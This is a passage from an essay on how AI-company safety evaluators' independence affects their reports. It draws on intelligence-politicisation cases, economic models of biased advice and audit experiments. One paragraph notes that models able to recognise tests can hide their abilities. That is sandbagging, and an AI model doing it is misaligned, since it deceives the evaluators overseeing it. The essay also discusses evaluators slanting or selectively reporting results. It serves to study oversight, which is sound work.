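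This sounds like the arrangement that made Kent resign, but the analysts now have their own bureau and head. They don't recommend policies, and the policy bureaus don't write intelligence assessments. Miller wants to remove the physical distance between analysts and policymakers but keep this division of work. He admits that analysts who join the policymakers' inner circle have to resist pressure to agree with them, and need their superiors' support to do so. If the bureau's head won't give that support, the analysts would lose much of their protection against that pressure.

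Gomez (2023), in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, would go further and put analysts inside policy offices at every level, while colleagues at their home agencies continue to supply traditional analysis. Gomez argues that officials rarely give guidance to analysts in a separate organisation, so many reports have little value to anyone. Separation also does nothing to stop policymakers from distorting a finished assessment. Brown similarly wants analysts involved from the start, and compares them with doctors and lawyers, who work closely with clients and still give them bad news.

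The comparison is only partly reassuring. A patient can get a second opinion, and opposing counsel can challenge a lawyer's argument in court, but a president may have nobody else to consult who has access to the same secrets. Gomez's plan keeps analysts at the home agency, who could provide a second opinion if they were free to contradict their embedded colleagues.

Gomez also cites reviews of past cases which found that policymakers rarely distort analysis openly. But most of those cases come from agencies that kept analysts and policymakers apart, so they can't show how often distortion would occur without the separation. Gomez credits separation with creating the analysts' strong commitment to objectivity and expects that commitment to survive closer contact with policymakers. That may be true of the CIA, which has had some 75 years to develop the commitment, but an AI company with a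 three-year-old evaluation team has less reason to count on it.

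## What happened when intelligence analysis and policy were kept apart, and when they were not?

Kent and Kendall argued mostly from their own experience. Governments have since investigated several cases in which analysts got something badly wrong or officials tried to change what they wrote. In Israel in 1973, politicians did not contribute to the analysts' mistake.

### Competing assessors

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had called up few of its reservists. Military intelligence, under Eli Zeira, was the only body that assessed the risk of war for the government. Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, decided whether to mobilise, with advice from the army's chief of staff, David Elazar. Zeira's analysts could see troops massing on both fronts, but they rated war unlikely until the last hours because they believed that Egypt would not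 attack before it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

A commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, blamed the analysts for holding to this theory despite repeated warnings. It recommended that Zeira and Elazar be removed from their posts, and it cleared Meir and Dayan of personal responsibility. The commission wanted several bodies to assess the same evidence, to keep one mistaken theory from misleading the whole government again. It recommended that the Foreign Ministry and Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, have their own research staffs and that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser. Military intelligence also set up a small unit to argue against its own prevailing view.

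Having several assessors helps little if they all share an assumption. Before Hamas's surprise attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, more than one agency was watching Hamas, but they mostly agreed that it did not want a war.

Analysts can also become attached to their own past judgements, wherever they work. Schmitt argues in *Truth to Power?* that analysts who have published and defended a view have an interest in seeing it upheld. He adds that for much of the Cold War, the CIA's prestige depended partly on correcting the Pentagon's estimates of Soviet forces, so even an agency with no weapons to buy had a reason to prefer one conclusion over another.

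In 1976, the United States had outside teams compete with its own intelligence analysts. Its agencies regularly wrote a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, which influenced defence budgets and arms control. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought these estimates understated Soviet progress and asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis". William Colby, then head of the CIA, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. The three teams, together known as Team B, worked from the same data as the government's analysts. Two studied technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives.

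The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978), in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, approved of the idea and thought the technical teams had been useful because the two sides there learned from each other. It was much more critical of Pipes's team. Members of the advisory board had helped choose the team, which represented only one part of the range of opinion, and the committee thought this made the outcome "predetermined". The team also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write an alternative to the new one. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous scholars, and somebody leaked a garbled account to the press.

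The committee did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to get a bleaker estimate. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had misled people, so it made sense to pick experts who had disagreed with those estimates. Malcolm Wallop argued that judging the quality of an estimate requires asking whether it was accurate.

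Wallop had a point, since a panel chosen for its opinions may still be right. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing habits such as mirror-imaging, in which analysts assume that an opponent thinks as they do. But Pavel Podvig, in *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* (2008), doubts that the Soviet Union could have won by striking first, the danger that Pipes's team stressed. He argues that the Soviet Union probably could not have gained anything from such an attack, because the result would have been too uncertain and American forces would have remained too formidable.

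Team B came from outside the estimating process, but people who wanted a grimmer estimate had helped choose its members. An AI company that picks its own outside testers could get a milder estimate in the same way.

### Iraq's weapons

American and British leaders justified the March 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by citing the country's supposed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American agencies, had concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Congress authorised force that month, and President George W. Bush decided to invade. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

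The council produced its estimate in about three weeks. Senators had asked for it before their vote, although George Tenet, the head of the CIA, thought existing papers already covered the subject (Warner, 2019, *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*). To meet the deadline, analysts copied large parts of twelve earlier publications. One analyst later said that they could hardly argue with the text, because they had written it all before. The public version left out many of the qualifications in the secret one.

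Three inquiries found serious errors by the analysts. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the analysts' main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the evidence. It found that they had assumed Iraq had banned weapons, interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit that assumption, and built new assessments on old ones without repeating the doubts. In 2005 the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb wrote that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. Much of the case on biological weapons came from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence was handling. He had invented his story, and the CIA did not get to question him until after the invasion.

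In Britain, the Butler Review (2004) found that the government's public dossier had gone to the limits of what the intelligence supported and had left out warnings about how thin some of it was. It recommended that future chairs of the Joint Intelligence Committee be clearly beyond influence, and so probably in their last job. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve renewable terms, so they lack this protection.

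The two American inquiries found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons, and the Butler Review found no deliberate distortion. Tenet has said that the judgements matched what his analysts had told the Clinton administration, which wasn't planning an invasion. That is decent evidence that political pressure wasn't the main cause. The evidence is weaker for the judgements on nuclear weapons, because analysts had become more alarmed after Iraq tried to buy aluminium tubes in 2001. The CIA thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were for rockets.

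Paul Pillar, who coordinated American intelligence on the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, thinks the inquiries looked for the wrong kind of pressure. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argued that analysts knew for months which findings the administration would welcome. Drafts that supported the case for war got through review more easily than drafts that complicated it. Officials also kept asking for more on the same few suspicions, so analysts wrote a lot about those and less about everything else. An analyst could respond to all this without noticing, so asking analysts whether anyone pressured them can't settle the matter, and Pillar's claim is hard to test. But Silberman and Robb partly agreed with him, since they thought analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt.

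### Raw reports at the Pentagon

A separate failure concerned Iraq's links with al-Qaida. The CIA's analysts knew of contacts between the two but saw little sign of real cooperation. In 2002, staff working for Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, went through the raw reports themselves and concluded that the relationship was close. They briefed the defence secretary, then Tenet, and in September senior White House staff. The White House briefing included a slide criticising how the intelligence agencies assessed such evidence. Feith's staff had left it out when they briefed Tenet, who was best placed to answer it.

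This was a case of stovepiping. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that the work was legal and authorised but inappropriate, because Feith's staff had in effect produced intelligence assessments without making clear to readers how far these departed from the agencies' consensus. Feith replied that policy officials must be free to criticise intelligence.

The CIA's training school had partly accepted this argument while the dispute was going on. *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, which Davis wrote in January 2003, explains that when analysts call something unlikely, they usually mean the odds are about three to one against it, and they move on to the next question. An official with a policy to pursue sees a one-in-four chance and wants to keep looking. Davis thought officials were entitled to question assumptions, ask for alternatives, and send analysts back to the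 evidence. Feith's staff could have done all of this, but instead they reviewed the evidence themselves and took their answer to the White House.

Later inquiries largely supported the analysts' caution about al-Qaida. The analysts did better on this subject, where officials openly challenged them, than on Iraq's weapons, where nearly everyone agreed. The disagreement gave them a reason to re-examine their evidence, though it would be rash to conclude that pressure improves analysis.

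An AI company could have the same problem if a product team reviewed the transcripts of a hacking test, decided that most of the successes were flukes, and gave the chief executive its own, lower estimate of the danger. The team might be right, but unless the evaluators saw its argument, they could not point out, for instance, that the model had repeated the supposed flukes in other tests.

### The Venezuela assessment

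In January 2025 Stephen Miller, a senior White House official, asked for an assessment of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The National Intelligence Council, whose acting chair was Mike Collins, concluded in late February that Venezuela's government probably wasn't directing the gang. On 15 March President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport alleged members. The act applies to citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so a court might reject the policy if the gang was acting on its own.

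On 20 March the *New York Times* reported the council's conclusion. Four days later, according to Emily Harding's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* (CSIS), Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, told Collins to "rethink" the assessment. Kent conceded that Venezuela might not have specifically directed the gang but called a link "common sense", according to Reuters' *US official's email on gang assessment sparks concern inside intel agencies* (2025). Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported that on 3 April he asked for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president.

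The council's final memo, dated 7 April, kept the main conclusion. The FBI partly dissented because it believed detained migrants who said some Venezuelan officials were helping the gang. The other agencies thought the migrants had an incentive to say so. Harding suspects the FBI gave the interviews more weight because it was closer to them, and notes that agencies tend to overvalue intelligence they have collected themselves. The memo explained this disagreement and listed developments that would change the analysts' minds.

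The government released the memo in early May after a freedom of information request. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said that the two opposed Trump and that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, but it gave no examples (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*). The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* cites a Fox News report that Collins had been associated with a former CIA official who signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop, a partisan controversy from the 2020 election. In 2026 an unnamed intelligence official gave another reason for the dismissals, saying that a staff survey had shown a toxic work environment and that the two had a history of politicising intelligence, but offered no evidence (Daily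 Sabah, *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI*).

Lillis (2025), in *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US*, wrote that it was unclear whether the dismissals had anything to do with the memo. The request for a new look may also have been innocent. Harding points out that a month had passed and new interviews with migrants had come in, and officials often ask analysts to revisit old work. That could explain the March email but not the April one, in which Joe Kent's stated reason was that opponents might use the document politically. Gabbard's office called the newspaper's account of the emails false. No official inquiry appears to have published findings on the dismissals, so the evidence in this case consists of leaked emails, accounts from unnamed officials and the suggestive timing of events.

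The analysts' conclusion survived, which is some evidence that the rules protecting it worked. But analysts elsewhere could see that these analysts' managers had been fired. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the firings, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on pleasing the president. The Straits Times' *'Little lily pads': US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (November 2026) cites two former officials and a current one who described analysts avoiding writing anything that conflicts with the White House's views. The officials did not say which topics these analysts avoid.

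### Who bends the assessment?

Gabbard and her critics accused each other of politicising intelligence, which can happen in two ways. Warner distinguishes top-down politicisation, in which leaders' preferences distort the analysis, from bottom-up politicisation, in which analysts slant it to suit their own preferences.

The bottom-up kind may be rare, but Warner gives a well-documented case. In the late 1960s CIA economists insisted that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. They changed their minds only in 1970, when Cambodian officers who had overthrown the country's ruler supplied proof. A CIA historian later interviewed some of those involved and learned that they had been determined not to give the military an excuse to extend the war into Cambodia. President Nixon had suspected this, and thought that anyone who deliberately slanted a report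 should be fired.

Without any separation, one person can both oversee intelligence and help make policy. Yuri Andropov ran the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and sat on the Politburo, which decided policy. In 1979 the KGB's alarming reports on Afghanistan supported the invasion he favoured.

Warner also describes a third kind, in which opponents of a policy use intelligence, or the charge of politicisation, to attack it. He suggests that some senators wanted the 2002 Iraq estimate mainly to show that Bush had made up his mind before seeing the intelligence. That is speculation about their motives, and senators about to vote on a war had an obvious reason to ask for an estimate. But his broader point that accusations of politicisation can be political is fair.

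### Pressure or neglect?

In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner tries to explain when leaders pressure analysts. He argues that a leader who hasn't committed to a policy can ignore an unwelcome assessment. Once the leader has publicly committed to a controversial policy and faces opponents who could block it, an unwelcome assessment becomes a threat, and a favourable one becomes valuable because it makes the government look united. Iraq fits this account, since Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, both had to win over sceptics at home.

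The Venezuela case, which came long after Rovner's book, also fits. The council delivered its conclusion in February, but the known demands for a rewrite began only after Trump had acted and the press had reported the contradiction.

Richard Betts and Stephen Marrin, who both study intelligence, think leaders more often neglect analysis than distort it. Betts argued in 1978 that the worst mistakes usually come from the decision-makers who receive intelligence, and only occasionally from the analysts who write it. Marrin (2017) argued that strategic analysis has little influence on American foreign policy, partly because policymakers often reach their own conclusions first. Mohr (2023), writing from an analyst's perspective in *Toward a More Constructive Conversation between Policymakers and Intelligence Analysts*, says officials rarely have time to read, give little feedback, and may treat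 intelligence as "optional equipment".

It is hard to tell whether pressure or neglect is more common, because pressure produces angry emails, leaks and inquiries, while an official who leaves a report unread produces no record. The two accounts are compatible, since Rovner expects leaders to neglect intelligence until they have something to defend. Closer contact between analysts and policymakers reduces neglect but makes pressure easier, a difficulty Kent also faced.

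### How accurate are analysts?

Famous failures give a poor idea of how often analysts are right. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, by David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian government intelligence reports by comparing the probabilities analysts had assigned with what later happened.

The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from events that would not, and senior analysts were better at this than junior ones. Their probabilities were close to how often the events actually happened. Their errors were mostly due to underconfidence, which means, for example, that events rated 80% likely happen 90% of the time. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy.

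The study is good evidence that professional analysts can forecast accurately, but it can't show that separation from policy made them accurate, because it has no comparison group of analysts inside policy offices. The forecasts also came from one unit, which Barnes had run and which was unusual in giving its forecasts as numbers. And an average over many forecasts is weak evidence of how well analysts predict rare surprises such as the 1973 attack.

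### Do these lessons apply to AI companies?

Little research seems to have tested them there, so the comparison rests mainly on reasoning about how the two kinds of work differ.

Intelligence analysts usually study foreign countries, but a company's evaluators study something their colleagues built, and they may own shares whose value depends on it. The closest parallel is an analyst who has to judge their own government's policy. Davis mentions officials who asked analysts to look again at the success of the strategic hamlet programme in Vietnam, which moved villagers into fortified settlements. An unwelcome finding reflected badly on people in the same government. Evaluators are in this position every time they test a model, so Kent's argument for a separate reporting line may be stronger for them than it was for his analysts.

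In other ways evaluators have an easier job. They can run a test again and read the transcript, whereas American analysts before the war could not question Curveball. If a product team disputes a score, the two groups can repeat the test together. But this advantage shrinks as models get better at recognising tests, because a model that recognises a test can hide its abilities, much as a foreign government conceals its plans.

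Evaluators also get less feedback than the Canadian analysts did. Suppose they estimate that each of ten releases carries a 1% risk of serious harm. If they are right, there is about a 90% chance that all ten will pass without serious harm. If the true risk is 5%, the chance is still about 60%. Ten releases without serious harm would therefore be weak evidence of whether the risk was 1% or 5%, and an executive might conclude that the evaluators always exaggerate. Safeguards make this worse, because a warning that leads the company to prevent an attack will look like a false alarm.

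Evaluators could partly remedy this by making forecasts that can later be checked, such as whether outsiders will get past a safeguard within a month, or what the next model will score on a test. The company could then see whose probabilities to trust, although someone who predicts test scores well may be no better than anyone else at predicting a rare disaster.

Evaluators can also politicise results from the bottom up. Some took the job because they fear advanced AI, and an evaluator who wants development to slow down has a motive to interpret an ambiguous result as dangerous. An executive who suspects this may distrust the evaluators, much as Nixon distrusted the CIA, and discount a sound warning.

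The biggest difference between American intelligence and an AI company may be who can contradict the person at the top. A president has authority over both analysts and policymakers, but American law requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, inspectors general and congressional committees can investigate, and 18 agencies employ people who may disagree. The FBI could put its dissent in the Venezuela memo because it had its own analysts and had seen the evidence. In an AI company, one chief executive typically employs both the evaluators and the product team, and often nobody else has tested the model as thoroughly. Collins lost his job despite the protections around American intelligence, so an evaluator with fewer protections is probably easier to remove.

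If Rovner's account applies to AI companies, the pressure on evaluators should rise once a chief executive has announced a launch or promised investors a new model, particularly if a regulator or the board could still stop it. Evaluators would therefore be safest if they finished interpreting their results before any announcement. Safety frameworks make evaluators' findings harder to ignore, because somebody has to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. But they also require costly safeguards if it has, which gives executives a stronger reason to care what the evaluators conclude.

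## Does an evaluator's position in an organisation change what it reports?

The intelligence cases differed in too many ways to show how much an analyst's place in the organisation had changed the analysis. Economists have studied the question with mathematical models of advice. Researchers in other fields have run experiments in which they randomly chose whom each expert worked for.

### What a biased adviser can get across

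*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the best-known model, in which an adviser knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, and the two want somewhat different decisions. The adviser can claim anything, and the decision-maker can't check it. Suppose the adviser is an evaluator who knows how dangerous a new AI model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the decision-maker is a chief executive who chooses how strict the safeguards will be, on the same scale. The executive wants the strictness to equal the danger, and the evaluator wants it to equal the danger plus some amount b, the evaluator's bias.

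Suppose b is 0.05, so the evaluator wants slightly stricter safeguards than the executive does. If the executive believed every report, an evaluator who had found a danger of 0.40 would report 0.45. The executive would learn to subtract 0.05, the evaluator would start reporting 0.50, and before long the numbers would mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that the evaluator can still convey some information by naming a broad category. The evaluator won't usually call a "medium" danger "high", because the executive would then respond more strictly than even the evaluator wants.

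The standard example assumes that every level of danger is equally likely and that each person's loss is the square of the gap between the safeguards chosen and the safeguards they wanted. An evaluator whose finding falls exactly on the border between two categories must be indifferent between the executive's responses to them. This makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N categories, the lowest has a width of 1/N − 2b(N − 1). That width has to be positive, so the largest possible N is the largest whole number for which

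2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When b is 0.05, N is 3. "Low" covers dangers from 0 to 0.13, "medium" from 0.13 to 0.47, and "high" everything above that. The executive sets strictness at the midpoint of the reported category, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An evaluator who finds a danger of 0.13 would like a strictness of 0.18, which is halfway between the first two responses, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

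The executive's expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss if all the categories were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal widths. When b is 0.05, the total is about 0.016, equivalent to a typical error of 0.13 on the scale. When b is 0.2, only two categories are possible, one from 0 to 0.1 and one for everything else, and the expected loss is about 0.061. The expected loss for an executive with no advice is 0.083, and advice is worthless once b reaches 0.25.

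An evaluator who fears advanced AI may want stricter safeguards than the executive does, while one whose bonus depends on the launch may want looser ones. In the second case b is negative and the categories reverse. With a b of −0.05, "low" covers everything from 0 to 0.53, and "high" covers only dangers above 0.87. The executive therefore learns little when an evaluator who favours release calls a model safe, but a great deal when the same evaluator calls it dangerous. An evaluator who leans towards caution gives precise reassurances and vague warnings.

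The executive in this model knows the bias b and allows for it, so nobody is fooled. But information is still lost, so the safeguards fit the danger less well, which harms the evaluator as well as the executive. Asking for a number instead of a category would not help an executive who can't check it. Real executives may also misjudge b and allow for too much bias or too little.

(The original proof contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) gave a correct version and confirmed that the theorem holds.)

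### Letting the adviser decide

A decision-maker who can't get precise advice could hand the decision over to the adviser. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares the two options. An adviser with full control chooses safeguards that differ from the executive's ideal by exactly b, so the executive's loss is b². The executive accepts the whole bias but benefits from everything the adviser knows.

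| Bias (b) | Categories the adviser can convey | Executive's loss when the adviser only advises | Executive's loss when the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this example the executive does better by delegating as long as b is below about 0.29. Dessein found more generally that a decision-maker should delegate to a better-informed adviser unless their conflict is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An adviser who expects a veto has a reason to choose whatever will avoid it, even if the evidence supports something else.

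OpenAI's chief executive can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, which is a broader power than a veto. Dessein's result is an argument against this arrangement, but it assumes that the adviser knows everything relevant except the decision-maker's preferences. Evaluators usually know less than the executive about what a model is worth to customers, and perhaps about other safeguards. The result therefore applies better to deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold than to deciding whether to release it, because the threshold decision depends mainly on what the evaluators have measured and how they interpret it.

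Delegating a decision to evaluators has an advantage over asking for their advice when there are many possible responses, such as different levels of access or monitoring. If the only options are to release a model or hold it back, an executive who always follows the evaluators' recommendation has in effect delegated the decision, and one who never follows it has no use for the advice.

Both models also assume that the adviser already has the information, whereas evaluators choose what to find out. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who makes that choice. An expert with the power to decide investigates whatever helps identify the action they themselves prefer. An expert who only advises knows that the decision-maker will discount such one-sided research, and so may have a reason to gather information that is useful to both. When this happens, advice works better than delegation. Evaluators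 with the final say might, for instance, spend their time investigating the dangers that worry them personally and neglect the question of how well the safeguards work.

### When the reader can check the data

The advice in these models is vague because the reader can't verify it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can withhold any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false claims. The buyer can also tell when something is missing. Milgrom showed that the salesman then discloses everything relevant to the purchase, even though he always wants to sell more. With a conflict of interest that large, unverifiable advice would be useless.

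Suppose a company tests a model and gets a danger score from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and that it always wants to look safer. If companies with scores of 6 or more keep quiet, readers will treat a silent company as an 8, the average of the hidden scores. Companies with a 6 or 7 would then look safer if they published. Once they do, readers treat silence as a 9, so a company with an 8 publishes too. This continues until only a company with a 10 has nothing to gain from publishing, so readers can infer that a silent company scored a 10.

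This is the strongest theoretical reason to pass on raw results. If an executive can see every score and transcript, an evaluator's bias has much less effect on what the executive learns. But the executive has to know which tests the evaluators ran. Suppose that half of all companies never ran the test, that their models are on average as dangerous as the rest, and that readers can't tell which companies these are. Companies with danger scores from 7 to 10 can then stay silent, and readers will treat them all as about 6.4, even one that scored 10, because some silent companies have no result to hide.

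Milgrom suggested modelling a case where the buyer can't verify how much data a salesman has, but did not pursue it. In the case he did work out, the buyer knows how much data exists but can take in only part of it, so the salesman reports the most favourable items and the buyer allows for this. To do so, the buyer must know how many items the salesman chose from. If a model's scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the lowest three of ten runs will average about 18, while all ten will average about 50. A reader who sees only those three and thinks there were no others will badly underestimate the model.

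*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most models of direct communication into those in which people can withhold information but not lie, and those in which they can say anything. An evaluation report has parts that fit each kind of model. A reader can check a transcript or a score, and with enough access can rerun the test. It is much harder to check whether the evaluators tried as hard as they could to draw out a dangerous ability, or which tests they considered but left out. A company could make omissions easier to detect by registering each test before it begins and logging every run, including abandoned ones, but this would not establish how hard the evaluators tried.

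### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

The models take the adviser's bias as given. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing an assessor's position can reduce it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor's report went to the state regulator, which could fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity.

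The rules already required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Still, nobody involved thought the system worked. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

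In a two-year experiment with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor about $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'. The remaining factories kept the old system, and the engineers checked some of them near the end of the experiment.

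Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of their readings for fine particles from boilers, an air pollutant, were within the legal limit. When the engineers took their own readings at those factories, 59% were over it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

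The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at factories in the new system, so the drop wasn't simply due to better auditors joining. Factories in the new system also polluted less, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

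This is strong evidence that an assessor's position affects reports, but much weaker evidence about which feature of the position matters, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, although the researchers did not randomise that change. Some false reporting also continued in the new system, where auditors put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' data.

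An AI company is in a similar position to a factory if it chooses its evaluators, can replace them, and benefits when they find that a model is below a threshold. That part of the result could well carry over, whether the evaluators are employees or outsiders. Even an outsider that takes no fee, such as METR, depends on companies for access. Repeat checks could carry over too. A second team might rerun a random fifth of the tests without telling the first team which ones.

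The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. Auditors and engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same equipment, so a large and consistent difference between their readings was a sign of misreporting. But two honest teams can get very different scores from the same AI model because one found better prompts. Evaluators also have less opportunity to invent data than the auditors did, since their software logs each run. They are more likely to hold back effort or slant their interpretation, and repeating a test with the same settings would reveal neither.

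Duflo and colleagues cite a study that is closer to the situation inside a company. At one credit rating agency, a business-oriented team rated complex bundles of debt, and a surveillance team also judged them. The surveillance team was more accurate, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same employer, so a difference in role may have been enough to change their judgements. But the agency did not assign staff to the teams at random, and the surveillance team may have had better analysts or better information.

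### Knowing which side one is on

The auditors in Gujarat had money at stake. Daniel Murrie, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues wanted to know whether experts would favour whoever hired them even with much less reason to. Earlier studies of real court cases had found that experts tend to favour the side that hired them. As *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains, such studies can't show whether working for one side changes an expert's opinion or lawyers hire experts who already agree with them.

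For the experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie's team paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score sex offenders on two standard measures of risk. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the setup. The experts had free training on both measures and returned three weeks later, believing they were consulting on a large legal case. A lawyer met each expert for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. Everyone then scored the same three main files, at a fixed fee per file. Only four experts guessed that the case was invented.

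One measure, the PCL-R, is a checklist for psychopathy on which a score of 30 or more usually signals danger. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. When Murrie's team paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary variation would produce a gap like that in fewer than 3% of pairs. The gap was smaller on the other measure, the Static-99, which is more standardised.

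Experience did not affect the size of the gap. When Murrie showed the participants their scores afterwards, they thought other kinds of experts were prone to this bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. If evaluators at AI companies are similar, their assurance that nobody has influenced them is weak evidence that nobody has.

Later experiments have produced less consistent results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and asked how credible the allegation was. Some participants were supposedly working for the defence, some for the alleged victim's side and some for the court. Their credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence emphasised evidence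 against the allegation more than those on the alleged victim's side did. Otzipka and Volbert had planned for at least 206 participants, and more than half of the participants were students, so they may have missed a modest effect on the ratings. They also describe another team's experiment that did not produce the bias.

Half the participants used a method designed for intelligence analysts, the analysis of competing hypotheses. They listed rival explanations in a table, marked how well each piece of evidence fitted each explanation, and looked for the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method did not significantly change their ratings or which evidence they emphasised. In earlier experiments, asking experts to consider the evidence on both sides had not removed the bias either. An AI company that tells its evaluators to be objective, or gives them a form for listing alternatives,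 may therefore get less protection from bias than it expects.

Of these results, the one most likely to hold in an AI company is that loyalty has more effect where an assessor has more discretion. It can have little effect when a program checks whether a model found a hidden flag in a computer system, but much more when an evaluator judges whether the model would give "meaningful" help to a novice or chooses what to put in a summary. Two evaluators who agreed on a rating might still give an executive different reasons for doubting it, as Otzipka and Volbert's participants did.

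Company evaluators also spend months with the people who built the model, whereas Murrie's experts spent fifteen minutes with a lawyer. That suggests a larger effect in companies, but his experiment can't establish it, because the experts were on one side of a legal case and knew what that side wanted. Evaluators may feel more loyal to their own team, or to other researchers who worry about AI, than to the company, and so lean towards caution.

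### Rank, and what to test next

None of these experiments varied an assessor's rank. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied rank at large American banks in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) and found that banks with stronger and more independent risk management tended to take less risk.

This is weaker evidence about cause, because the banks chose how much standing to give their risk officers. A cautious board may both pay its risk officer well and avoid reckless lending. If so, promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank might not change how it lends.

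Ellul and Yerramilli also measured how much risk the banks took, not how truthfully their risk officers reported it. A powerful officer could make a bank safer by blocking bad loans while writing the same reports as a powerless one. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that senior evaluators at AI companies would have more influence on releases, but almost none to the idea that they would describe a model more accurately.

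Direct evidence about AI evaluators seems to consist mostly of what they disclose about themselves. METR, for example, admitted that good relations with companies affected which unflattering claims it left out of a report. But Murrie's experts show that people may notice little of their own bias, so such disclosures may be incomplete. His design would be fairly easy to adapt. A researcher could give experienced evaluators the same transcripts and scores, tell half of them that the model is their own employer's next release and the other half that it is a competitor's, and ask whether it has reached a threshold. Varying how much interpretation the task requires would show whether the gap between the two groups grows with discretion, as it seemed to in the courts. A company could run this experiment with its own staff, but it would have to mislead them briefly, and they might then distrust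 the transcripts they are given in later evaluations.

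## What has happened at AI companies when safety findings stood in the way of a release?

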